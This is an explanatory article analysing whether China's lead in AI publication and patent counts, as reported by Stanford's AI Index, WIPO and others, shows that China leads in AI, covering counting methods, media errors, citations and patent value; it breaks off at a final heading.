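# The claim that China leads the world in AI papers and patents

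## Where does the claim come from, and what are the figures?

Chinese institutions publish more papers about artificial intelligence (AI) than those of any other country, and most of the world's newly granted AI patents are Chinese. Organisations that keep count include Stanford University, the publisher Elsevier and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks. Journalists and officials repeat the totals, often as evidence of which country is ahead in AI.

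People use these numbers to make two different claims, and easily move from the first to the second. The first is that China has the most AI papers, citations and patents in certain databases, which anyone with access to them can check. The second is that China therefore leads in AI. This assumes that the country with more papers and patents also has better or more useful AI, which counts of papers and patents can't show.

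### Papers, citations and patents

An AI publication is a journal article, conference paper, preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) or similar work that a database classifies as being about AI. A publication gains a citation when a later publication lists it as a reference. A country's citation share is the percentage of all citations to AI publications that go to that country's publications.

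A patent application is a request for a patent, and it counts in application statistics even if the patent office rejects it. A granted patent is one that an office has examined and approved. A patent generally holds only in the territory of the office that grants it, so a company that wants to protect one invention in China, Japan and the United States may file three applications and receive three patents. Statisticians call this group a patent family and can count it as one invention rather than three patents.

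### The AI Index

The figures in most news stories come from the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The latest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), came out on 13 April 2026. Its figures for papers and patents cover 2024 because the records take a long time to complete.

In 2024 China produced 17.8% of the world's AI publications and the United States 7.3%. Chinese publications received 20.6% of citations and American ones 12.6%. The gap is far larger in patents. Offices worldwide granted 131,121 AI patents that year, and China had 74.2% of them, compared with 12.1% for the United States. The American share of patents peaked at 42.8% in 2015, and China's was under 20% a decade ago.

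Europe and India both published more AI papers than the United States in 2024, though press coverage usually treats the matter as a contest between the United States and China. Europe had 11.1% of publications, and India had 7.6%, slightly more than the United States. Europe's share of citations, 19.5%, is close to China's.

Stanford HAI reports American strengths in the same paragraph as China's lead in the counts. American organisations produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations produced 30. The research group Epoch AI lists a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, is historically important or is highly cited. The United States also still has what the institute calls "higher-impact patents", meaning that later patents cite American AI patents more. The heading above the paragraph is "China leads in research, while the U.S. leads in notable model development."

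The publication share needs more care than the other two. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of the publications for 2024, because the database had no usable record of where the authors worked. The year before, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), that unknown portion was only 20.7%, and China's share was 23.2%. Anyone who sets the two editions side by side will see China drop from 23.2% to 17.8% in a single year and may take it for a retreat. It is almost certainly nothing of the kind. Leave out the publications of unknown origin and China's share comes to about 29% in both years, with the United States near 12%. (This assumes that the missing affiliations are spread evenly across countries, which nobody has shown.)

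### Last year's numbers as this year's news

Within a week of the release, some older figures were circulating as new findings. The clearest case is *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), which the technology news site The Next Web published on 19 April as a report on the 2026 edition. Here are its figures for China beside those of both editions.

| China's share of | Stanford HAI, 2025 edition (data for 2023) | Stanford HAI, 2026 edition (data for 2024) | The Next Web, April 2026 |
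|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications | 23.2% | 17.8% | 23.2% |
| Citations to AI publications | 22.6% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| Granted AI patents | 69.7% | 74.2% | 69.7%, described as filings |

The publication and patent figures are a year old, while the citation figure is current. The Next Web gave the 23.2% and the 20.6% in one sentence, as though both described the same year. The article also says Chinese entities filed 69.7% of all AI patents, but that figure is their share of patents granted. Patents are often granted years after they are filed, and a country's share of filings may differ from its share of grants.

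These errors don't change the ranking, since China leads on all three measures in both editions. Nor do they consistently favour one side, because the old numbers overstate China's published share of papers and understate its share of patents. But they mislead anyone following the trend, since a reader who saw the same percentages in 2025 would conclude that nothing had changed. A summary on the aggregator site daily.dev, *Stanford AI Index 2026*, repeats the two outdated figures and the word "filings".

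Other writers got the year right, including Rogelberg (2026), whose Fortune article *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* used the 2024 citation shares of 20.6% and 12.6%. There are also small discrepancies in the source itself. Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter, *Research and Development*, lists 59 notable American models and 35 Chinese ones, while the full report lists 50 and 30. The web page may use a later snapshot of the data, since Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list.

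### What Chinese outlets made of it

Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported on the AI Index in *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), which a Chinese government website carried on 15 April. The headline mentions only China's leads, and the article opens with the country's first place in publication volume, citations, patent output and industrial robots. But the fifth paragraph reports that the United States still produces more top-tier models and higher-impact patents and outspends every other country on AI. The article does not conclude that China leads in AI as a whole.

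Five days later, the Pakistani broadcaster ARY News published *China tops AI patents, publications in new Stanford report* (2026), a close paraphrase of Xinhua's text that still mentioned the American lead in models and patent impact. It also repeated Xinhua's statement that the report had come out "on Monday", which by then implied the wrong date.

Two official statements from July 2026 are more one-sided. Both draw on WIPO's figures for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. On 17 July, the People's Daily (人民日报), the Communist Party's main newspaper, ran a short item on its app titled *世界知识产权组织：中国生成式人工智能专利数量全球领跑* (2026), or "WIPO: China leads the world in number of generative AI patents". It reports that inventors in China accounted for nearly 77% of the generative AI patents published in 2024 and 2025. It also names the foreign companies among the ten largest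 applicants, including SoftBank of Japan in first place and Alphabet, Microsoft and IBM from the United States. It doesn't cover how good anyone's models are or how often later patents cite American patents.

Two weeks later Yang Fan, spokesperson for the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade, told a press conference that China's stock of generative AI patents kept an "absolute lead". 张 (2026) reported the remark in *我国生成式人工智能专利保有量全球领先*, an article for the official newspaper Guangming Daily. Yang introduced the figure by saying that technological breakthroughs were turning into patents across the board, which comes closer than anything in Xinhua's article to treating patents as a measure of technical standing. But Yang claimed a lead only in patents and, like the People's Daily, left out American models and patent impact. The council also had a commercial reason to talk about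 patents, because its affiliated agencies prepare applications for clients. Yang also reported how many AI applications these agencies had handled, including more than 2,300 at one of them.

The omission of the United States counts only slightly against these two accounts. Both were based on a WIPO release about who files patents, so they had less reason to mention model rankings than an account of the AI Index, which gives the American and Chinese advantages in the same paragraph.

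State media can put China second when they compare AI models rather than papers and patents. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) reported that the best Chinese models had come within about 3% of their American rivals, the smallest gap on record.

Coverage is much the same in outlets the state does not directly own. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), a business publication's report on the AI Index, credits the United States with more top models and high-impact patents, and China with more publications, citations and patent grants. The boldest headline comes from the technology channel of Phoenix, a commercial news site, which announced in August that China ranked first in core patents such as AI. But the article itself, 凤凰网科技's *外媒：中国专利申请量领先全球 AI等核心专利位居第一* (2026), summarises a Nikkei Asia story about Japan's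 decline in patenting and describes China and the United States together as the leaders in AI. It also quotes a Japanese professor, Koichi Sumikura, who says that Japanese firms have turned to higher-quality applications and that a falling number is not necessarily bad.

None of these six Chinese publications uses the paper and patent counts to argue that China leads in AI overall, so they don't support the assumption that this inference comes from Chinese propaganda. But six is a small sample, and three of the articles were in English for foreign readers, so we can't safely generalise to everything that Chinese officials tell a domestic audience.

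### The same inference in the West

Much of the stronger language started at Stanford. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the institute's digest of the 2026 edition, has a passage headed "The Lead Evaporates", which says China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". The passage begins with the old American advantage in model size, performance, research and citations, then describes Chinese and American models trading places in the rankings, and ends by contrasting America's strength in models with China's in paper and patent counts. A reader could easily conclude that papers and patents had helped to erase the lead, but the direct evidence in the passage is the model rankings.

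Headline writers then dropped some of the qualifiers. Fortune's headline for Rogelberg's article dropped "appears to" but kept "nearly". SiliconANGLE's headline, *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026), published on the day of the release, dropped both, although the article itself describes the lead as "all but" gone.

Futurism, an American technology site, went furthest. In *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*, Wilkins writes that if there really is an AI arms race, China is "clearly taking the lead". Wilkins starts with publications and citations, then turns to industrial robots, and then to patents, "where the story really gets ugly", giving the correct 2024 figures of 74% for China and 12% for the United States. Wilkins mentions only afterwards that the top American model still outranked the top Chinese one, by 2.7% in March 2026, but in the next paragraph names investment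 as the one category in which America leads. Wilkins omits the higher-impact patents, which Xinhua had mentioned.

Wilkins also cites a paper by economists as confirming the patent story, because it finds that American AI patents are concentrated in a few large private firms. The description fits a 2026 working paper by Hanming Fang, Xian Gu, Hanyin Yan and Wu Zhu. If that is the paper, it supports Wilkins only in part. Its summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI), *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, reports this concentration, but also reports that Chinese AI inventors cite frontier American research far more than American inventors cite Chinese research. The four economists take this as a sign that China still depends on American knowledge.

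American officials had put the counts to work years earlier. On 1 March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the White House under the chairmanship of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, released its final report. In the chapter on patents, NSCAI's *Intellectual Property* (2021), the commissioners warned that AI patent applications from China outnumbered those from the United States. They added figures for patents of all kinds: 1.4 million applications at China's patent office in 2019 against 621,000 at the American one. (Their text calls this roughly three to one. It is a little over two to one.)

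The commissioners were more careful about what the counts prove than many who came after them. They wrote that China's patent numbers had created "the narrative that it has 'won' the innovation race", and they acknowledged doubts about the quality of the patents. They worried that the volume could do harm regardless of quality, because American inventors must show that their ideas appear in no earlier document anywhere, including Chinese applications. They were also promoting reform at home. They held that American courts had made it too hard to patent software and biotechnology, and they wanted the president to declare intellectual property a national priority.

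The commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within the next decade, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), so it did not think China was already ahead either. In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the NSCAI wrote that the government must "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". Critics saw the report as a call to arms, and The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* described it that way.

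## What does China's lead in AI papers show?

In the broadest counts, Chinese institutions publish two to three times as many AI papers as American ones. The lead narrows at selective conferences, and the United States still has slightly more of each year's hundred most-cited papers.

### How the AI Index counts papers

Stanford HAI takes the English-language computer science records from OpenAlex, a free database of more than 260 million research publications. A program called the CSO Classifier then picks out the ones about AI. It searches each title and abstract for the names of about 15,000 computer science topics, 2,369 of them within AI, and for wording close to those names. It then drops topics that don't fit with the others and adds the broader fields that the remaining ones belong to. For 2024, this method found about 258,000 AI publications, or 40.9% of all the computer science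 publications in the database.

The next step is to give each paper a country. What matters is where the authors work, so a paper by a Chinese researcher at Stanford counts as American. If a paper names no institution, OpenAlex may infer one from the author's other recent work. Every country on the paper then gets one full count, a method called whole counting. If two authors work in the United States and one in China, each country gets one paper. (The published shares add up to 100% even though some papers count more than once, so strictly they are shares of all the counts given out.)

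Some of these choices lower China's share. The English-only rule leaves out everything that Chinese researchers publish in Chinese, and Hong Kong has a separate entry. But an article in an obscure journal counts as much as a paper that thousands of researchers build on. This raises China's share, because its lead is larger in AI publishing as a whole than at the most selective conferences.

Other choices of method could overstate or understate China's lead. Whole counting favours countries whose researchers often write with foreigners, since each country gets a full paper for part of the work. Fractional counting would give the United States two-thirds of the paper in the example and China one-third. Restricting the count to computer science may also miss AI research in other fields, as Stanford HAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition.

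Whether China produces more AI research than the US, UK and EU combined can depend on how papers are counted. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) reported that finding for 2024 from a study called *DeepSeek and the New Geopolitics of AI*. The AI Index's figures for the same year put the United States and Europe together slightly ahead of China, with 18.3% against 17.8%, though its "Europe" is a wider group than the EU and the UK. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, used fractional counts and left out papers whose country was unknown. Hung's provisional figures for 2025 give China 35.9% and the US, UK and EU a combined 27.2%.

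Hung's figures also show that China's lead is neither new nor steady. China first passed the United States in 2005 or 2006 and reached 28.7% of the world's AI papers in 2010. Its share fell to 17.0% in 2015 and then began its present climb.

### Papers without a country

China's share of papers in the AI Index appeared to fall between 2023 and 2024, but this coincided with a jump in papers whose country is unknown. Stanford HAI thinks that jump probably reflects changes in the database's records. To compare the two years fairly, we can divide each country's share by the share of papers whose country is known. China's share for 2024 is then 17.76 ÷ 60.75, or 29.2%.

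| Share of AI publications | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Country unknown | 20.65% | 39.25% |
| Country known | 79.35% | 60.75% |
| China, of all papers | 23.20% | 17.76% |
| China, of papers with a known country | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| United States, of all papers | 9.20% | 7.29% |
| United States, of papers with a known country | 11.6% | 12.0% |

China's fall disappears, and so does the American one. (The 2026 edition describes the American fall as three percentage points, but the figures in the two editions give 1.9.)

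There is some reason to doubt that the papers of unknown country come from the same mix of countries as the rest. In 2023 they made up 20.65% of publications but received only 7.54% of citations, so they differ from the other papers in some way. Affiliations go missing when, for example, authors write an institution's name in an unusual form or have published little before, and either could be more common in some countries.

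China's true share for 2024 could therefore be somewhat above or below 29.2%, but its lead over the United States is secure. The United States would draw level only if its share of the papers whose country is unknown were about 27 percentage points larger than China's. Among papers whose country is known, its share is 17 points smaller.

### Citations per paper

In 2023 China had 23.20% of AI papers and 22.60% of citations, while the United States had 9.20% of papers and 13.03% of citations. Dividing a country's share of citations by its share of papers gives its citations per paper relative to a world average of 1. The result is 0.97 for China and 1.42 for the United States, so the average American paper drew about 1.45 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. Europe's figure is 1.37 and India's is 0.66. Leaving out papers whose country is unknown would lower the Chinese and American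 figures but not change the ratio between them. The shares for 2024 give a similar ratio, about 1.5.

A few heavily cited papers can raise an average, though. The most-cited papers of 2023 included OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, Meta's on Llama 2 and Google's on PaLM-E. The typical American paper may be much closer to the typical Chinese one than the ratio suggests.

Hung finds the opposite, that Chinese papers have averaged more citations than American ones since about 2019. Hung's data also come from OpenAlex, by way of OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, so the database can't explain the difference. But OECD.AI selects papers differently. According to its *OpenAlex Methodological note*, a paper on computer vision or language processing counts only if OpenAlex also tags it as artificial intelligence or machine learning, and institutional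 affiliations are available for only about 51% of AI papers. OECD.AI also offers counts that divide a paper and its citations among its authors, which reduces the credit a country gets for a small part in a highly cited paper.

These differences could account for some of the disagreement, but Hung's averages for 2025, about 38 citations per paper for China and 15 for the United States, are hard to believe. Hung downloaded the citation data in early 2026, when papers from 2025 were at most a little over a year old. A paper that young would be a great success with 38 citations, so 38 can hardly be the average for a third of the world's AI research. Perhaps the series counts the citations that papers of any age received during a year. Until someone explains these numbers, the AI Index gives the safer comparison.

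Hung also finds that, among the eleven countries and the EU that the study compares, China has about 48% of "high-impact" AI papers but only 38% of all AI papers. The threshold for "high-impact" is very low. OECD.AI requires a paper's citations divided by its age in years to exceed 0.946, so a one-year-old paper needs only one citation. The finding suggests that other researchers ignore a smaller share of Chinese papers, but the United States could still lead in papers with thousands of citations. Hung warns that neither measure can establish that Chinese research is better.

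Elsevier's studies use a different database, the company's own Scopus, and show how much China's position has changed. Its 2018 report, *Artificial Intelligence: How knowledge is created, transferred, and used*, ranked Europe first by volume of AI papers, China second and the United States third. That year's AI Index used Elsevier's data and attributed 28% of the AI papers published in 2017 to Europe. In 2016, American authors were cited 83% more often than the world average. Chinese authors were still cited less often than Americans, although their citation rate had risen by 44% since 2000.

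By January 2023, when the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published an analysis made with Elsevier, China was ahead in highly cited papers too. It had produced about 43,000 AI papers in 2021, roughly twice the American number, and had 7,401 papers in the most-cited tenth, about 70% more than the United States. A slightly smaller share of China's papers was therefore highly cited.

### The hundred most-cited papers

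The AI Index also lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. Stanford HAI takes the top 150 from OpenAlex, checks them against Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, and cuts the list to 100. Each country on a paper again gets a full count, so the national totals add up to more than 100.

| Papers in the top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
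| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

The American decline has been steady, while almost all of China's gain came in 2024. The 2024 figures are the least certain, because recent papers are still collecting citations and the list may change. Australia also gained that year, going from 2 papers to 14. Part of the American decline may have come from companies, which now publish fewer of the most-cited papers.

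Hong Kong's separate entry matters more here than in the total count. Hong Kong had 15 papers in the 2024 list, some of them probably written with mainland colleagues. China and Hong Kong together had between 41 and 56, depending on how many they share. If at least six of Hong Kong's papers had no mainland author, the combined figure would be higher than the American one.

### Selective conferences

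Citations take years to build up, but a conference selects its papers within months. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 papers submitted to its main track in 2025, or 24.5%, according to Xiamen University's *NeurIPS 2025 showcases cutting-edge AI research* (2025). *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) analysed all the papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 and found that China had overtaken every other region to become the largest contributor, and was also growing fastest.

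Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, a page of conference statistics, lists 12,046 authors in China and 9,058 in the United States. South Korea comes third with 1,120. China's share of the authors in the eight countries listed is 46%, and the American share is 35%. Both would be a little lower if the list covered every country. The figures may also include authors of 251 rejected papers, and the Chinese total probably includes Hong Kong. (The Chinese University of Hong Kong alone has 439 entries, close to the 455 for all of Australia in eighth place, yet Hong Kong doesn't appear on the list of countries.)

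Even on this generous count, China has only 1.3 times as many authors as the United States at NeurIPS, compared with about 2.4 times as many papers in the AI Index. The comparison is rough because authors and papers are different units, but China's lead is clearly much smaller at NeurIPS.

At another leading conference, the order reverses among the papers that the organisers rate most highly. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) presents most of its papers as posters and chooses about 4% for a talk. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) found that Chinese institutions had about 40% of the author affiliations on posters at the 2026 conference and 30% on the papers chosen for talks. For American institutions it was the other way round, about 30% of posters and 40% of talks. (The title overstates the first result, since 40% is the largest share but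 not a majority.)

### Do Chinese researchers mostly cite each other?

A country with many researchers will receive many citations from its own people even without favouritism. But rankings have a problem if researchers show home bias, which means citing their compatriots more than the quality of the work would explain.

In *Paper Tiger? Chinese Science and Home Bias in Citations* (2024), the economists Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay tried to measure how much researchers over-cite work from their own country. They estimated how many citations each country's papers would receive if only the size of the countries mattered, and counted domestic citations above that level as home bias. For instance, if a country produced a fifth of the papers in a field, about a fifth of its researchers' citations should go to domestic work. China had the largest home bias of any major country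 in nearly every field studied. After this bias was corrected for, China ranked fourth in the world for citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

That ranking is for science as a whole, so we can't use it to correct the AI figures. The excess may not all be favouritism either, because researchers in one country may cite each other because they work on the same problems. But if AI follows the general pattern, China's 20.6% share of AI citations overstates its influence abroad, and its place in the top 100 may do so too.

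Home bias can't explain China's results at NeurIPS as easily, because reviewers come from many countries and judge papers without seeing the authors' names.

### Quantity without quality?

China supplies more authors to NeurIPS than any other country and contributed to 41 of the year's 100 most-cited AI papers, so it is no longer true that China publishes many AI papers but few good ones.

It is still partly true as a claim about averages. Relative to the number of papers each country published in 2024, an American paper was about 2.7 times as likely as a Chinese one to reach the top 100. But China publishes so many more papers that it can come close to the American total of highly cited papers even if a much smaller share of its papers are highly cited. Anyone who wants to use the research will care more about the total than the share.

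## What does China's lead in AI patents show?

About three-quarters of the world's new AI patents come from China, whether they are counted by patent office or by where the inventors live. American AI patents still receive more citations, and few of the newest Chinese inventions have patents in other countries.

### How the AI Index counts patents

Stanford HAI starts from PATSTAT Global, a database that the European Patent Office compiles from the records of patent offices around the world. Software translates titles and abstracts into English and searches them for AI terms. A second search uses classification codes, which patent offices assign to mark an area of technology such as neural networks. Stanford HAI merges the results, groups the patents into families and counts each family once.

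The AI Index then assigns each family to the country whose office granted its first patent. Samsung might apply to patent a speech recognition method in South Korea, China and the United States. If the Chinese office approves it first, the AI Index counts the patent as Chinese, even if Koreans invented the method in Seoul. Likewise, a Huawei invention counts as American if the American office approves it first. The 74.2% is therefore the share of AI inventions first patented in China, which could differ from the share invented by people in China or owned by Chinese companies.

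Foreign companies hold many Chinese AI patents. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the working paper behind the SCCEI summary, ranks the holders of AI patents granted by China's patent office. Microsoft, IBM and Google are among the ten largest in language processing, and Samsung and Microsoft are among the ten largest in speech. But Chinese companies and universities take most of the places in these rankings, and some of the foreign firms' inventions were probably patented elsewhere first, so the AI Index would not credit them to China.

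China's lead also depends on its large population. Per 100,000 people, South Korea had 14.3 new AI patents in 2024, Luxembourg 12.3, China 7.0 and the United States 4.7, according to Stanford HAI.

### Do other counts agree?

A count by inventor gives almost the same result. The US National Science Board's *Translation to Impact* (2026), part of a statistical series that goes to the president and Congress, credits inventors in China with 75% of the AI patent families granted in 2024. It counts each invention once and, if the inventors live in different countries, splits the credit between them. Since this is so close to the AI Index's 74.2%, foreign companies' patents can hardly be what puts China ahead. (The two sources define AI differently, so the closeness may be partly luck.)

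The choice seems to matter more for India. The AI Index counts about 530 AI patents first granted there in 2024. NCSES, the statistical agency that prepares the board's figures, credits inventors in India with 954 in its *International priority patent families granted, by technology and selected country or economy* (2026). Perhaps the difference arises because many Indian engineers work for foreign companies that patent first in the United States. The word "international" in that title is misleading, because the count includes inventions patented in only one country.

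The figures that Chinese officials quoted in July come from WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026). The report covers only generative AI, which made up 8.7% of all AI patent families published in 2025, and it includes applications that no office has yet approved. Of the roughly 56,700 generative AI patent families published in 2024 and 2025, more than 43,000 had inventors in China.

The patent data company IFI CLAIMS counted 107,279 AI patents granted worldwide in 2025, 83% more than three years earlier. The AI Index's higher count for 2024, 131,121, isn't evidence of a fall, because the two sources use different lists of keywords and codes to identify AI patents. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) doesn't say how many of the patents were Chinese.

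| Count | What it includes | How it assigns a country | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | AI patent families granted in 2024 | Office that granted the first patent | China 74.2% |
| National Science Board | AI patent families granted in 2024 | Where the inventors live | China 75% |
| WIPO | Generative AI families published in 2024 and 2025, including applications | Where the inventors live | China about 76% |
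| Fang and colleagues | AI patents granted in China and the United States in 2023 | Office that granted the patent | China 183,302, United States 48,197 |
| IFI CLAIMS | AI patents granted worldwide in 2025 | No split by country | World 107,279 |

Fang and colleagues report far larger numbers than the AI Index because they define AI much more broadly. Their definition covers about a fifth of all patents in both countries. Its largest category is planning, ahead of computer vision and hardware.

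Their figures also suggest that China's lead has little to do with AI in particular. In 2023 China's patent office granted 3.8 times as many AI patents as the American office, but it also granted 3.9 times as many patents of all kinds. AI patents made up 20.5% of the total in China and 21.2% in the United States. The gap in applications across all fields is similar. According to Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026), a report on WIPO's yearly statistics, innovators in China filed 1.9 million patent applications in 2025 and those in the United States filed 489,766. So a good explanation of China's lead in AI patents has to account for its lead in patents overall.

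### Few of the inventions have patents abroad

Applying for patents in several countries is expensive, so companies tend to do it only for inventions they expect to make money from. WIPO therefore treats patent families published in at least two jurisdictions as a rough guide to commercial value. In 2025 there were 3,297 of these in generative AI, about 9% of all generative AI families published that year, down from about 14% in 2023.

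WIPO says that Chinese applicants file mostly at home but gives no separate percentage for them. Its totals do set an upper limit on the share of China's generative AI patent families that are international. China had at least 43,000 families across 2024 and 2025. Only 18,862 were published worldwide in 2024, so at least 24,000 of China's were published in 2025. Even if all 3,297 international families published that year were Chinese, they would be just under 14% of China's total for 2025. The real share must be well below that, because American, Japanese and European companies file abroad too.

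Patents filed only in China can still be valuable. State Grid, the Chinese electricity utility, has 1,144 generative AI patent families, and it has little reason to protect its methods in countries where it doesn't supply electricity. Many applicants also file at home first and abroad later, so some of the newest families will become international. But a patent that is valid only in China can't stop anyone from using the invention elsewhere, which limits how much China's lead in patents affects competition in other markets.

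### Citations favour the United States

Researchers often use forward citations, which are references to a patent in later patents, as a rough sign of influence. American patents received 51.9% of the forward citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%, according to Stanford HAI. Japan was third with 6.9%.

Stanford HAI contrasts America's 51.9% share of citations with its 12.1% share of patents, which exaggerates how much more often American patents are cited. The citations are to fifteen years of patents, while the 12.1% is for 2024 alone, and the American share of new patents was as high as 42.8% in 2015. Older patents have also had longer to collect citations. Used together, the two sets of shares would imply that the average American patent receives almost 11 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. On the broader definition used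 by Fang and colleagues, the two countries' patent offices granted nearly equal numbers of AI patents between 2010 and 2023, about 660,000 in the United States and 652,000 in China. With equal numbers, the American advantage in citations per patent would be only about 1.7 to 1. The true ratio is probably somewhere in between.

The AI Index's other measure, the share of patents that nobody has cited, deals with age much better. Stanford HAI uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. Here a first citation takes the place of a death. For each month after publication, the method takes the patents that are still uncited and old enough to observe, and works out what fraction of them remain uncited at the end of the month. It then multiplies the fractions together:

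S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … , up to time t

In this formula, n is the number of patents still uncited and d is the number that get their first citation. If 10% of patents get a first citation in one period and 20% of the rest get one in the next, then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, are still uncited. A patent published last year counts only toward the first twelve months of the calculation, so China's many young patents don't automatically make its result worse.

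By the end of the ten years on the chart, 44% of Chinese AI patents remain uncited, compared with 42% of South Korean, 35% of European, 32% of Japanese and 19% of American ones. China does badly on this measure, but only slightly worse than South Korea, and the United States is the outlier.

Part of the American advantage may come from how patents cite each other. Inventors and examiners in every country mostly cite domestic patents, much as researchers favour papers from their own country. American law also requires applicants to disclose the relevant earlier documents they know about, which produces long reference lists. If American patents cite more documents and most of those are American, American patents will collect more citations even if they are no better. Stanford HAI accepts that home bias and citation habits may affect its results, and notes that researchers dispute how well citations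 measure technological impact.

The National Science Board looks only at the most-cited 1% of patent families in the world. In 2010, 2.7% of American AI families were in that group, and by 2021 1.7% were. American families are still overrepresented among the most-cited patents, but much less than they were.

### Which country draws on the other's technology?

Fang and colleagues built their own classifier because they found the one used by the American patent office unreliable. They took a language model trained on patent texts and trained it further on patents that people had labelled as AI or not AI. On labelled patents held back for testing, 97.0% of those it marked as AI were AI, and it found 91.3% of all the AI patents. The figures for the American office's classifier were 40.5% and 37.5%. Fang and colleagues then applied their classifier to 7.7 million American and 5.4 million Chinese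 patents. They had no labelled Chinese patents to test it on, so its test results apply only to American patents. For the Chinese patents, they checked instead that those it selected cited American AI patents unusually often and used similar vocabulary.

To find out how much Chinese patents draw on American technology, they calculated this ratio:

(Chinese citations to American patents ÷ number of American patents) ÷ (Chinese citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents)

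A result of 1 would mean that Chinese patents cite a given American patent as readily as a given Chinese one. The same calculation in reverse shows how much American patents draw on Chinese technology. Both ratios have risen since about 2005, so the two countries' technologies have become more connected. But Chinese AI patents cite American patents more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than other American patents do. Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI inventors rely more on American technology than Americans do on Chinese technology. (In this study a "Chinese" patent is any patent granted in China, including Microsoft's and IBM's, so some of the apparent reliance may be American companies citing American patents.)

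The AI Index appears to contradict this. It says that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while American patents "appear far less often in Chinese ones". The accompanying chart shows citations between countries but gives percentages only for each country's total, not for the citations between any two countries.

Both accounts could be correct, because the AI Index counts citations, while Fang and colleagues adjust for how many patents there are to cite and how often each country cites its own. Suppose the two countries have equal numbers of patents. American patents make 1,000 citations, 50 of them to Chinese patents, and Chinese patents make 200, 40 of them to American patents. American patents then cite Chinese patents more often than the reverse, but Chinese patents depend more on American technology, because a fifth of their citations are to American patents, while only a twentieth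 of American patents' citations are to Chinese ones. The sentence in the AI Index may also come from reading the chart backwards. Either way, the adjusted measure better shows which country relies on the other.

### Subsidies and the value of patents

Many Chinese local governments used to refund patent fees or pay a bonus for each patent granted. Patents also helped companies qualify for tax breaks and academics win promotion. These incentives rewarded even patents that nobody intended to use. In January 2021 the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), the country's patent office, told local governments to end subsidies for applications by that June and to phase out those for granted patents by 2025.

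China's share of new AI patents rose from 69.7% in 2023 to 74.2% in 2024. Subsidies for applications can't be the main reason for the rise, though payments for granted patents were still being phased out.

Fang and colleagues tested the idea that Chinese AI patents exist mainly to collect subsidies. If they do, investors should take little notice when a company receives one. They estimated each patent's value from how far the owner's share price moved relative to the market around the time of the grant. AI patents were worth more than other patents in both countries, although the average patent was worth less in China.

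This is good evidence that some Chinese AI patents have commercial value, but it covers only publicly traded companies. Investors may also be paying more for anything connected with AI. Because the study compares Chinese AI patents with other Chinese patents, AI patents could be valued more highly even if many patents in both groups were poor. SCCEI says the higher valuation extends to patents held by Chinese universities, but universities have no share price, so this method can't value their patents.

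For universities and state-owned companies, Fang and colleagues looked instead at whether private companies cite their patents. They report that Chinese private companies are more likely to cite AI patents from the state sector than from other private companies, by 0.533 to 0.467. But the 0.533 is the sum of two rates, 0.321 for state-owned companies and 0.212 for universities and research institutes. Each rate already allows for how many patents the group owns, so adding them isn't meaningful. Compared separately, private companies are most likely to cite each other's patents, and less than half as likely to cite one from a university or research institute. State-sector patents are of some use to private companies, but the study doesn't show that they are more useful than private ones.

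CNIPA's survey of patent holders also found that companies used 48.1% of their patents to make products in 2022, while universities used 3.9%. The survey calls this share the "industrialization rate". It covers all fields, so the rates for AI could be different. But universities play a larger role in AI patenting in China than in the United States. Five of the ten largest holders of Chinese AI patents are universities, while all ten of the largest holders in the United States are companies.

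### AI companies with few patents

Some of the best-known AI companies hardly appear in AI patent statistics. IFI CLAIMS's *Inventing AI* (2026) found 35 patent filings worldwide from OpenAI in 2025 and 8 from Anthropic. It found no patents from xAI or from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model shook stock markets early that year. Samsung filed the most AI applications, 2,162. WIPO suggests that OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and on moving quickly.

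One company can also change a country's position. Japan went from 398 generative AI patent families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, overtaking South Korea for third place. Most of the increase came from SoftBank, which had almost 3,000 families published in 2025, nearly all filed in 2023.

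## Do papers and patents tell us who leads in AI?

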